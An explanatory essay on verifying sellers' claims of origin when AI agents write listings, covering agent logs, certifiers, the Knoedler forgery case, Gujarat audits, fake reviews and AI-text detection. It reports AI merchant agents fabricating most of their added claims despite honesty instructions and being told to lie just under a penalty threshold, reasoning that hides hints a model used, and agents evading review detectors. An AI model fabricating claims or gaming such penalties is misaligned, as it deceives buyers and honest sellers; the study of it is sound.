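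The paper demonstrates its method on only two sessions and gives no figures for how often the links are right. Software copies the records exactly, but a language model selects which ones to link to each claim. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. An auditor of honey listings should do the same, because a model that wrongly links an email to "Alder Valley" would make an invented origin look documented.

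The delay from recording agents' actions seems manageable. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before an agent takes it, and storing a record that reveals later tampering, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, a listing that took 50 actions would take less than half a second longer. Current practice is well behind what this shows is possible. The same paper counts 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools for tracing agents' evidence, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to claim, and the descriptions it reviewed did not establish that anyone could detect tampering with the traces.

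### What a log can't settle

The seller holds the log and can delete it, edit it, or show the auditor a different agent's log. Sending the marketplace a hash of the log every evening would make later edits detectable, but it wouldn't stop the seller from giving the agent false material. The seller could set up an email account in a supplier's name and write "all our honey comes from Alder Valley", and the agent would link to that email.

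Records held by other companies solve only part of the problem, as Luitel (2026) argues about buyers' agents in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. If an agent orders a shirt after its user told it only to look, the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service may each have accurate records, but none links the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records. Google's payment protocol for agents already keeps some of this evidence, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would require certain agents acting for users to record their actions as they happen.

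Neither measure is aimed at sellers' agents, but the idea also applies to them. If the supplier's invoice number appears in the shop's log and in the listing, an auditor can ask the supplier for its copy of the invoice. If the supplier is invented, its copy will match too, so the auditor also has to check that the supplier exists and has honey to sell.

A real supplier may also lie, and if the agent copies the lie and links the email, the auditor will mark the claim as supported. The log still narrows the search, because it shows the auditor whose statement to investigate.

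Logs often include the model's written reasoning, but this is an incomplete record of why the model acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The share will differ for newer models, but an auditor who finds no mention of profit in the reasoning still can't conclude that profit played no part. Records of what the agent did, such as the invoice it opened and the label it wrote, are better evidence.

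## Experts and certifiers

Few shoppers will read an agent's log or visit a valley to count hives, so they rely on someone else to check. A certifier is a third party that examines a good or a seller and vouches for a claim. The economists Asseyer and Weksler describe the usual arrangement, in which the certifier evaluates a good against a given standard and the seller shows buyers the result. The seller usually pays for the evaluation.

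### What a certifier sells

Sellers buy certificates because certified goods sell for more, but a certificate raises the price only if dishonest sellers have more trouble getting it than honest ones do. Suppose shoppers think half of all Alder Valley honey labels are false, so they pay $14 for a jar instead of the $20 they would pay if they knew it was real. If a certifier gives its seal to 95% of the real valley honey it examines and 10% of the relabelled honey, about 90% of the sealed jars will be real, and a shopper should pay nearly $19 for one. If it passes 95% of both, a sealed jar is still worth $14.

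A certifier must be competent enough to pass genuine items more often than fakes, and John Drewe's forged papers fooled even a specialist. It must also be independent of the seller, because a certifier that loses customers when it rejects their items will reject fewer. It needs something to lose if it passes a fake, such as its licence or reputation. Nobody should be able to copy the certificate or move it to another object, as Ely Sakhai did.

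An old and respected firm seems to meet most of these conditions because it has expertise and a reputation to protect, as the Knoedler gallery in New York did.

### The Knoedler gallery and Mr. X

Buyers treated the name of the Knoedler gallery, which opened in 1846, as a certificate, even though the gallery was the seller and not a third party. Between 1994 and 2008 it sold 32 paintings as works by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other Abstract Expressionists. It had acquired them from Glafira Rosales, a Long Island dealer, and a painter in Queens had forged all of them. The Art Newspaper's *Former Knoedler boss Freedman will tell her story in court* puts the gallery's takings at around $60 million.

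Much of what we know comes from *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (Gardephe, 2015), a ruling in two of the buyers' lawsuits. The judge was deciding whether the cases should go to trial, so he interpreted disputed facts in the buyers' favour. Ann Freedman, the gallery's president, denied wrongdoing and said that Rosales had duped her.

Rosales said that most of the paintings belonged to a family that wished to stay anonymous. The gallery called the original collector "Mr. X", Freedman also called him "Secret Santa", and the story about him kept changing.

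| Date | Where the paintings had supposedly come from |
|---|---|
| 1994 | A named collection, through a gallery in Madrid (five works by Richard Diebenkorn) |
| June 1998 | Mr. X, a European émigré in Mexico, bought from the artists on business trips. His family later disposed of the letters. |
| 2000–2001 | The artist Alfonso Ossorio helped Mr. X buy, and Mr. X paid in cash |
| November 2003 | The dealer David Herbert was the adviser |
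| November 2008 | Ossorio advised first and Herbert gradually took over after 1951. The buying stopped in 1964. |

Some of this story came from the gallery. Freedman at first testified that Rosales had brought up Ossorio, but later said that she and her staff had "surmised" his role. Rosales then confirmed it. In June 1998 Freedman asked whether the collection included a Pollock, and seven weeks later Rosales reported that it did. An AI agent that tends to agree with customers could respond similarly to their leading questions.

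The gallery's researchers looked for a link between the paintings and Ossorio, and later Herbert, and found none. Both men were dead by then, so neither could deny a link.

Knoedler's profits grew as the evidence got worse. In 1998 the gallery paid Rosales $155,000 for a Rothko and sold it for $320,000. In 2004 it sold Domenico and Eleanore De Sole another Rothko for $8.3 million, having paid $950,000 for it. In 2007 Pierre Lagrange paid $15.3 million for a Pollock that had also cost the gallery $950,000. Freedman's share of the gallery's profits rose from 10% to 15% in 1998, to 25% in 2002 and to 30% in 2008. In 2007 she earned more than $1.3 million.

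A real Rothko would have cost the gallery far more than $950,000. Rosales's low prices were a warning sign, but they also made the business so profitable.

### Experts who had only looked

The De Soles had come to the gallery for a painting by Sean Scully, but Freedman had none and showed them the Rothko instead. Domenico De Sole asked her to put what she had told them in writing, and she sent a letter listing eleven people, most of them scholars or curators, who had "viewed" the painting. Eleanore De Sole took this to mean that the people listed thought it was real.

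Nearly all the experts on the list later testified that they did not authenticate art. Many added that Freedman had never asked them to, and that they had not said whether any of the works were genuine. The letter may therefore have been accurate about who had seen the painting and still have misled the buyers, like the label "Packed in Alder Valley" on imported honey.

Experts and museums also relied on each other. David Anfam, who wrote the standard catalogue of Rothko's paintings, said he would be surprised if the Beyeler Foundation in Switzerland had exhibited one of Rosales's pictures while doubting its authenticity. The gallery used such exhibitions, along with its list of viewers, in place of the ownership records it lacked. A buyer who treated the museum, the scholar and the gallery as three independent opinions was therefore overcounting the evidence.

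The people who gave negative opinions gave them to Freedman. In 1994 and 1995 Diebenkorn's family told her that at least two of the five Diebenkorns looked wrong. In 2003 IFAR, the art research foundation, rejected the Ossorio story and reported that it could not "currently support" adding one of the Pollocks to the artist's body of work. Jack Levy had bought that painting for $2 million on condition that IFAR's review was favourable, so he got his money back. The De Soles bought their Rothko in 2004, and Freedman's letter named Herbert as the adviser.

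In December 2007 the Dedalus Foundation, which catalogues Robert Motherwell's work, began telling Freedman that seven of Rosales's Motherwells were forgeries. The gallery hired a laboratory to defend two of them, dated 1953 and 1955. In October 2008 the laboratory reported pigments that did not exist until ten years after those dates, and marks that suggested someone had used an electric sander. Rosales signed the last version of the Mr. X story the next month.

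A grand jury subpoena followed in September 2009, and Freedman left soon afterwards. In 2011 a laboratory hired by Lagrange found paints in his Pollock that weren't sold until after the artist died in 1956. Knoedler closed on 30 November, and Lagrange sued the next day. Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013. John Howard, who had bought a fake Willem de Kooning, settled on 2 December 2015, according to Center for Art Law's *WYWH Knoedler Trial Uncut Week 1* (2016). The De Soles settled during their trial two months later, so no jury decided what Freedman had known.

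### What each party gained by not asking

Freedman asked questions but kept selling without answers. In May 2005 the gallery asked Rosales to sign a statement that the owner guaranteed the works' authenticity. Rosales was "not comfortable" with that clause and warned that pressing the owner might endanger the business. The gallery removed the clause and kept the paintings. If it had insisted on the owner's name, it would probably have lost its most profitable supplier.

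Freedman's best argument is that she bought some of the pictures herself, including a Pollock for $280,000. People don't usually pay that much for something they know to be worthless. Gardephe replied that the gallery was regularly doubling its money on Rosales's paintings at the time, so Freedman might have seen the Pollock as a good investment. He added that she used her own purchases to promote the rest.

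The experts and museums had less money at stake, but they gained access to pictures that nobody had seen before. Anyone who called a new Rothko a fake could expect an argument and perhaps a lawsuit. A polite remark carried little risk, although Grossman LLP's *Aftershocks of Knoedler Forgery Scandal* notes that a court let claims proceed against Oliver Wick, one of the experts on Freedman's list.

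Buyers gained the least from staying quiet. According to Gilbert (2014), the gallery argued that experienced collectors have a duty to check a work and can't rely on a dealer's reputation. This is an odd position for a firm that used its reputation to sell pictures. Gardephe thought a jury could reject the argument, since even IFAR had needed months of research and many specialists to assess one Pollock. After the purchase, though, owners have a reason not to investigate, because the findings could destroy the work's value.

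The gallery's 165-year reputation didn't prevent any of this. Its president received a share of each year's profits long before the fakes came to light, while the company would bear the loss when they did. The company's money was also hard to reach, since its accounts showed $23.9 million in distributions to its parent company when it closed. According to Center for Art Law's *WYWH Knoedler Trial Uncut Week 2* (2016), the judge kept the parent in the case because a jury might find an "overall element of injustice or unfairness" in treating the two companies as separate.

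### Why authentication boards closed

Several artists' estates and foundations used to run authentication boards, which examined works and declared them genuine or not. A rejection could be extremely expensive for the owner. Adler's law review article *Artificial Authenticity* (2023) notes that a fake Warhol is unmarketable, while a real one sold for $195 million in 2022.

Owners therefore had good reason to sue. In 2007 the film-maker Joe Simon-Whelan sued, alleging conspiracy and fraud, after the Warhol board had twice rejected his Warhol self-portrait. The case ended in 2010 without a ruling against the board, but the Warhol Foundation had spent about $7 million on its defence. The foundation announced the board's closure the next year. The committees for Jean-Michel Basquiat and Keith Haring closed in 2012. The Pollock board had already closed in the 1990s, so no official body could rule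 on Rosales's Pollocks.

American courts have usually sided with authenticators, but the cost of defending a lawsuit can ruin an authentication board even if it wins. If one rejection in 200 leads to a lawsuit that costs $7 million to defend, each rejection costs the board an average of $35,000, far more than it could charge for an examination. Approving a doubtful work costs the board nothing unless someone later proves the work inauthentic.

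The boards often gave no reasons for their decisions, and Simon-Whelan alleged that the Warhol Foundation, which owned many Warhols, profited from keeping others off the market. Closing a board that has a conflict of interest has some benefit. But the closures also removed a place where a buyer could get a clear "no", and a seller can now truthfully say that no board has rejected a work.

Private expert opinions are weak evidence of authenticity because sellers choose which ones to show. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of approving a particular fake. If the experts judge independently, a seller who consults eleven of them has a 91% chance of getting at least one approval, and can show it to the buyer without mentioning the other opinions. An AI agent could send the same photographs to every expert in the field in an afternoon.

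### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Even a certifier that never lies may have a financial reason to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a certifier that has no competitors and can choose what to disclose. In a class of markets, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and it can still collect a large share of the gains from trade.

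Suppose jars of honey are worth anything from $0 to $20, spread evenly, and only the sellers know what each jar is worth. A certifier charges $10 and gives the same seal to every jar that isn't worthless. Sealed jars are worth $10 on average, so buyers pay $10 for them. Buyers assume that any jar without a seal is worthless and offer nothing for it. Almost every seller then pays $10 for the seal and gets $10 for the jar. The certifier ends up with all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn almost nothing because nearly every jar has the same seal.

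If the certifier printed each jar's exact value on its seal, it would earn much less. Its most profitable flat fee would be $5. Sellers with jars worth more than $10 would pay it, and the others would sell without a seal for $5, the average value of their jars. The owner of a $10 jar would end up with $5 either way. The certifier would collect $5 from half the jars, or $2.50 per jar overall, a quarter of what it earns with the uninformative seal.

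This depends on buyers treating a missing certificate as a bad sign. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain that buyers will do so when sellers order the certificates, because a seller without one seems to have something to hide. When buyers order the certificates, they can't infer anything about the good from a missing one. Stahl and Strausz also find that a certifier who sells to buyers has an incentive to obstruct transparency.

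*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that in Lizzeri's model, producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) extends the theory to sellers who are unsure of their goods' quality, so that testing can produce data the seller doesn't already have. In the model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller knows by offering certificates at several prices and letting buyers see which one the seller picked. But it makes its tests less informative than it could, even when testing is free. If the cheaper certificate, meant for weak sellers, came with an informative test, strong sellers would be tempted to choose it because they would expect to do well. To prevent that, the certifier would have to leave strong sellers more of their profit. In one worked example, it does no informative testing.

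If that holds for provenance, the certifier will provide too little of the part that buyers need most. A shop owner who bought honey from an unknown supplier may sincerely but wrongly believe that it came from the valley, and only new evidence can correct the mistake. The model assumes that certifiers report honestly and follow their published rules. Lizzeri shows that competition between such certifiers can lead to full disclosure. When buyers can't see whether a certifier did any work, competition can have the opposite effect.

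### Auditors in Gujarat

That happened in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year. The auditors needed qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports. But the factories chose and paid them. A factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the necessary visits and laboratory work cost up to 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors were apparently reporting measurements they had never taken.

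Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They left about half of the factories under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost and a small profit.
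- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges recheck some factories audited under the old system, to measure lying by the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for dust and soot, with 73% just below it. The colleges found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

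The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The factories also polluted less, and the reductions came mostly from the worst offenders, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

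Fixed fees alone would probably not have worked. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a profit-seeking certifier restricted to a flat fee can earn just as much by making its certificates vaguer. The Gujarat auditors couldn't make their reports vaguer because they had to report specific pollutants in a standard format.

### Would it work for honey or paintings?

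A marketplace could copy most of the design. It could charge every honey seller a small levy, assign inspectors at random so that the seller's agent can't pick the most lenient one, and send a second inspector to recheck some of the hives. How many hives it should recheck depends on the penalties for lying.

The back-checks are harder to apply to provenance. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. A second inspector can count hives or ask the beekeepers' association about a membership, but can't watch last summer's harvest. A second expert checking a painting's past owners may have only the same papers to read as the first. If the same forged letter fooled both experts, they would agree, and a bonus for agreement would reward them both.

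The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, but a honey seller who gets a strict inspector can move to another website, unless the marketplace is too important to leave. The marketplace also has a conflict of interest if it earns a commission on every jar. It is still better for the marketplace to pay the inspector than for the seller to do so, because the marketplace doesn't depend on any one shop.

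### When applications arrive in bulk

Ten experts who spend two hours on each claim can examine about 800 claims a month. If sellers' agents submit 8,000, the experts can either cut each examination to twelve minutes or keep honest applicants waiting up to ten months. An agent can also write ten follow-up letters for every question an expert asks.

Application fees help because they make sellers pay to submit a false claim of origin. Suppose a certifier charges $50 and passes 10% of false claims. A relabeller who keeps reapplying under new shop names will need ten attempts on average, costing $500, to get a seal that adds $6,000 to the value of 500 jars of honey. Only a fee above $600 would make this unprofitable. An honest seller with 500 jars could afford that, at $1.20 a jar, but a beekeeper with 50 jars would pay $12 a jar, the entire premium. A certifier that recognizes repeat applicants,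 for example by keeping samples of the honey they submit, can charge much less.

Cheats can also avoid the examination by forging the certificate. A buyer can defeat most of these forgeries by looking up the certificate number on the certifier's own website or checking a digital signature. An invented certifier is harder to counter. Drewe invented one, and an agent could set up a dozen, each with a working database of certificates. Buyers then need a trusted list of real certifiers, and someone has to check the certifiers that apply to join it.

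### Authentication services on marketplaces

Some resale marketplaces already examine goods in bulk. Sellers on StockX, a site for trainers and other collectable goods, and in eBay's authentication programme generally send the item to an inspection centre, which forwards it to the buyer if it passes. The marketplace chooses the inspector, and the seller can't swap the item after inspection because it goes straight to the buyer.

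Inspectors still make mistakes. In March 2025 a federal judge in New York held StockX liable for selling 37 pairs of counterfeit Nike shoes, 33 of them to one customer. The ruling doesn't give an error rate because it covers only the pairs that Nike and that customer identified, out of millions of sales.

Software can do part of this work. Entrupy sells a device that photographs a handbag's material under magnification and compares it with images of genuine and fake bags, and has advertised accuracy above 99%. A buyer can't judge the device by overall accuracy alone, because if 2% of the bags are fake, a machine that approved every bag would be 98% accurate. The buyer also needs to know what share of fakes get through, including those made by counterfeiters who own the same device.

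Marketplace inspection centres check whether an object is counterfeit, which leaves traces in the stitching or glue. Honey labelled with the wrong valley has no such flaws. To verify its origin, a centre would need the same outside records and visits as any other certifier. It would also have trouble discovering its own mistakes. Some buyers of fake shoes notice and complain, but buyers of mislabelled honey don't, so a marketplace that measured errors by counting complaints would report almost none, even if its inspectors had approved every jar without opening it.

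## Reviews and reputation

Online marketplaces examine few goods themselves. Instead, they ask buyers to rate each purchase and show the ratings to later buyers. This system covers every sale at almost no cost, so it scales better than any laboratory or certifier, but buyers can only rate what they notice.

### How ratings keep sellers honest

A seller with a good rating expects future customers to pay for it, and cheating today's customer puts that income at risk. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) measured this risk on eBay in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*. A typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and hurt sales much less. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain this with a model in which sellers make less effort once their reputation has suffered.

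*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much more buyers will pay a seller with a good reputation. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new names with no track record. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the usual name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

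Ratings work this way only if buyers learn what they bought. *The Value of Reputation* (Lei, 2011) cites Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato's condition that quality must be "perfectly observed after transaction" and that the rating must reflect what was observed. Lei studied eBay auctions of invitations to open a Gmail account, which easily meet this condition.

Reviews are less reliable for baseball cards, because most buyers can't grade a card, and those who never send it to a grader have no reason to complain. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato bought ungraded cards on eBay, half of them from sellers who claimed high quality, and had professionals grade them. They found that some buyers paid more for cards with impressive claims without getting better cards.

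### Five stars for the wrong honey

Honey buyers can tell when a parcel is late, a lid leaks or the taste is unpleasant, but they can't tell whether the honey came from the valley named on the label. A seller who lies about its origin but delivers a good product on time therefore earns sincere five-star reviews.

The relabeller may earn better reviews than the honest shop. Honest valley honey makes a profit of $6 a jar, and relabelled honey makes $15. A relabeller could spend $3 a jar on faster delivery and a prettier lid and still make twice the honest shop's profit. Shoppers who sort by rating would then see the relabelled honey first, even if all its reviews were real.

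Something similar may be happening with books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, in which books with a lot of apparently AI-written text reached the top sales ranks. None of these books disclosed using AI. Readers who knew whether they enjoyed a story still couldn't tell who or what had written it. The comparison with honey is loose, since not disclosing an author is different from inventing one. Software that detects AI text also makes mistakes.

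### Leaving before anyone finds out

A bad rating only hurts sellers who plan to stay. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received negative feedback more often just before leaving than over their whole time on the site. Some may have cheated their last customers on purpose, though a seller whose business is failing may also just become less reliable at shipping orders. Cabral and Hortacsu add in the earlier version of their paper that sellers who leave may return under a new name. Other sellers could build a good record by buying things on eBay, since purchases also earned feedback.

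Going by the postcard experiment, selling under a new name would lower the price of a $20 jar by roughly 8.1%, or $1.62, while a false label adds $12. A relabeller who opened a new shop for every batch would still keep more than $10 of that premium per jar. The penalty for being new may be larger on a marketplace that puts well-reviewed sellers at the top of its search results.

AI makes new shops cheap to create, so one agent could run ten at once and close each one when customers start asking questions. Checking who owns each business would make this harder, but a marketplace that checks only email addresses would treat them as ten unrelated sellers.

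### How the trade in fake reviews works

Sellers can buy fake reviews instead of waiting to build a reputation. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade in private Facebook groups in 2020. It reports about 23 groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews each. That is about 13,000 requests a day, although some sellers may have posted the same product in several groups.

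The seller posts a picture of the product, and a group member replies by private message. The member buys the product on Amazon at full price and writes a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price and fees through PayPal, and sometimes adds a commission. Which?'s *How Facebook fuels Amazon's fake reviews* (2022) found that several of the agents who recruit reviewers opened with the same message, which suggests that they had one boss or were one person with several profiles.

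Because the reviewer really buys the product, Amazon records a genuine purchase. The arrangement also costs the seller little. Suppose a relabeller's honey costs $5 a jar and the marketplace takes $3 of each sale. Refunding a $20 purchase costs the relabeller $8 plus postage and any commission. Fifty five-star reviews therefore cost a little over $400, while false labels on 500 jars bring in $6,000.

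Reviews without a purchase are even cheaper. Brokers sell them for as little as £4, according to Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) warns that honest sellers who lose customers to rivals with bought reviews are tempted to buy some themselves.

Estimates of the share of fake reviews vary with the platform and with who makes them. A British government study from 2023, cited in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, concluded that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. The review site Trustpilot removes about 6% of its reviews as fake. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* cites The Transparency Company, which examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services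 and judged nearly 14% of them likely fakes. All these figures depend on a method of detecting fakes, so they miss the most convincing ones.

Britain's competition regulator estimates that reviews may influence up to £23 billion of consumer spending a year, according to Lewis Silkin's *Amazon gives undertakings to CMA on fake and misleading reviews* (2025). Fake reviews are now illegal in Britain and the United States.

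### What happened when better models came out

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without classifying individual reviews. They compared the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. The control group was reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, since AI is less likely to have invented those.

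After these dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star reviews fell by nearly half a point. New models, not price cuts, drove the change. Lerman and colleagues think businesses were probably using AI to attack their competitors.

On Amazon, by contrast, He and colleagues saw sellers buy only positive reviews. Cost may explain the difference. To get a negative review from a confirmed buyer, a seller has to pay for a rival's product and can't recover the money, whereas an unverified negative review only has to be written.

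The Trustpilot evidence is indirect, however. The reviews did not become measurably more alike, although one might expect them to if more came from the same few models. Trustpilot may also catch fake praise more often than fake criticism, which would make AI-written reviews look more negative than they are. The effect is also tiny, though the method measures only the extra activity in a single week, not how many AI-written reviews were already there.

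### Can anyone recognize an AI-written review?

In the main experiment of *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 288 British adults each read 50 Amazon reviews, half real and half written by ChatGPT. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance, and identified only 36% of the fakes. Seven general-purpose chatbots did worse, with accuracy between 36% and 50%, and together identified only 9% of the fakes. One of them, Grok-3, classified every review as real.

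The researchers made the fakes hard to spot by first studying real reviews, then asking ChatGPT for varied lengths, slang and about five mistakes in every ten reviews. People tended to distrust glowing reviews, whether real or fake, so a forger could make a fake more convincing by adding a small complaint.

Software built to detect AI text does far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested commercial detectors on human texts from before 2020 and on AI versions of them. The best detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human Amazon reviews and missed at most 0.5% of the AI ones. It also remained accurate when the researchers passed the AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero missed about half or more of the humanized text in most categories. Pangram charged about a sixth of a cent to check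 a short passage, so a marketplace could screen a million reviews for around $1,600.

These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off score on the same texts they used to test it. Their human Amazon reviews were also longer, averaging 80 words compared with 30 in the sample behind the ChatGPT experiment. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged nearly 2% of the human Amazon reviews, a rate that would produce almost 19,000 false accusations per million short, genuine reviews.

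Forgers can also adapt. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught nearly everything that newer models wrote from a simple prompt. When a model first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its output. Nobody has shown that this works on short reviews, but a seller's agent has thousands of real reviews to imitate.

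As with sellers' papers, AI writing doesn't make a review fake. Amazon and Trustpilot let customers use AI to describe a real experience, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text. Fake reviews can also come from people, as those from the Facebook groups do. The Transparency Company was confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million of the 73 million reviews it analyzed, but it judged about 10 million to be fake. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, flagging them would have missed more than three quarters of the fake reviews.

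### Who reviewed what, and when

He et al. looked for sellers who buy reviews rather than for the reviews themselves. They compared about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had used Facebook to ask for reviews with 2,714 competing products. They built a network that connects two products if the same person reviewed both.

Two ordinary products rarely share a reviewer, because their reviews come from millions of scattered customers. Sellers who buy reviews draw on the same small pool of people, so their products form tight clusters. In one study, researchers trained a program on 80% of the products in their sample and tested it on the rest.

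| Evidence given to the program | Products classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% |
| Ratings, timing, length and similar data | 81% |
| Words in the reviews | 77% |
| Pictures | 60% |
| Everything | 86% |

Shared reviewers beat timing and similar data by only one point. Their main advantage is that a seller can't easily change them. A seller can spread reviews over several weeks or ask for different wording, but will find it harder to recruit reviewers who have never worked for anyone else.

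In the sample behind these scores, sellers had bought reviews for over a third of the products. If sellers on a marketplace do so for only 5% of products, about four in five of the products that the network program flags will have no bought reviews. He and colleagues suggest showing suspected products lower in search results, partly because automatic bans would encourage sellers to buy fake reviews for their rivals' products.

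New products are vulnerable to fake reviews. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that organized groups can quickly dominate a product's first reviews, which then mislead both shoppers and detection software.

AI agents could also break up the clusters by running 10,000 accounts that each review one suspicious product and a dozen ordinary ones. The agents can write the reviews for free, but each account still needs an address, a payment card and a purchase. Only the marketplace can see when 40 accounts share a card or device.

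| Evidence | How a forger can get round it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Imitate real reviews | Anyone |
| Dates of reviews | Spread them out | Anyone, though only the platform still has the ones it deleted |
| Shared reviewers | Use each account less often | Partly public, but complete only at the platform |
| Shared cards, devices and addresses | Pay for separate ones | The platform |
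| Purchase | Buy the product and refund the buyer | The platform |
| Refund | Pay in cash or gift cards | The payment company |
| Recruitment messages | Move to another app | The messaging service |

Amazon has argued that outsiders can't reliably identify fake reviews because they lack its data. Regulators have trouble getting these data too. Canada's Competition Bureau (2024), which is investigating Amazon's marketing practices, obtained a court order in 2023 for information from Facebook's owner, Meta. But in March 2026 an appeal court refused the Bureau's request for Amazon's transaction data (Mach, 2026, *FCA rejects Competition Commissioner’s data request amid alleged Amazon ‘fake reviews’ investigation*). The judges found the scope of the request too unclear, and Amazon said the four product categories in the request covered billions of products. The investigation continues, and the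 Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

Purchase records are the best defence against text that costs nothing to write, but even a confirmed buyer can't vouch for the honey's origin.

### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace that can't check claims might still make lying unprofitable through how it responds to complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a rule to do this, called the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP). It applies to the same AI merchants that fabricated 63% to 80% of their added claims under competitive pressure, despite an instruction to be honest.

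In each round of the simulation, the platform sees only the complaint rate *D*:

*D* = *p*(misled) × *H* + *p*(satisfied) × (1 − *H*) + noise.

*H* measures the harm from false claims and can be thought of as the share of buyers the listing misled. It rises with the amount of fabrication and with the seller's reputation, because trusted sellers reach more buyers. *p*(misled) is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and *p*(satisfied) is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The platform can't tell the two kinds of complaint apart.

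The platform then lowers the seller's reputation by

*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

- *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as zero to five stars.
- τ (tau) is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. Below it, the penalty is zero.
- λ (lambda) sets how much harsher the penalty is for sellers with a high reputation.
- *c* is the overall strength of the penalty.

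Reputation also recovers each round by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1.

Yang and colleagues set τ at about 0.075, somewhat above the 5% of satisfied buyers who complain in their simulation. A real platform could estimate that 5% from the sellers with the fewest complaints. They set λ at about 3.6 because they assume that buyers question a trusted seller's claims less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. Without the extra severity that λ adds, sellers with no reputation would be penalized 4.6 times as heavily as the most trusted sellers for the same lie. A platform can't tell from complaints alone how much trust reduces them, so the value of λ depends on that assumption.

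Suppose two sellers both have four stars, so *r* is 0.8. Let *c* be 0.5 and the recovery rate 5%, values chosen here only to make the arithmetic easy. One seller is honest, and the other misleads half its buyers, 35% of whom complain.

| Step | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate, *D* | 0.05 | 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Complaints above τ | 0 | 0.125 |
| Severity, *c*(1 + λ*r*) | 1.94 | 1.94 |
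| Penalty, *P* | 0 | 0.24 |
| Recovery | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| New reputation | 0.81 (4.1 stars) | 0.57 (2.8 stars) |

If the platform forgave no complaints, the honest seller would also lose 0.097 and fall to 3.6 stars in a single round.

In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They kept 89% when the researchers removed the forgiven margin, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 96% under each of three established methods of scoring sellers. Buyers gained because liars with low ratings sold less. For all four language models that played merchants, CARP had the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers.

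The researchers also told merchants about the forgiven margin and instructed them to lie just enough to stay inside it. A merchant that calculated perfectly could have misled about 2% of buyers without penalty. The models lied far too much, lost their reputations and still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A more capable model might stay inside the margin.

### Did the merchants learn to be honest?

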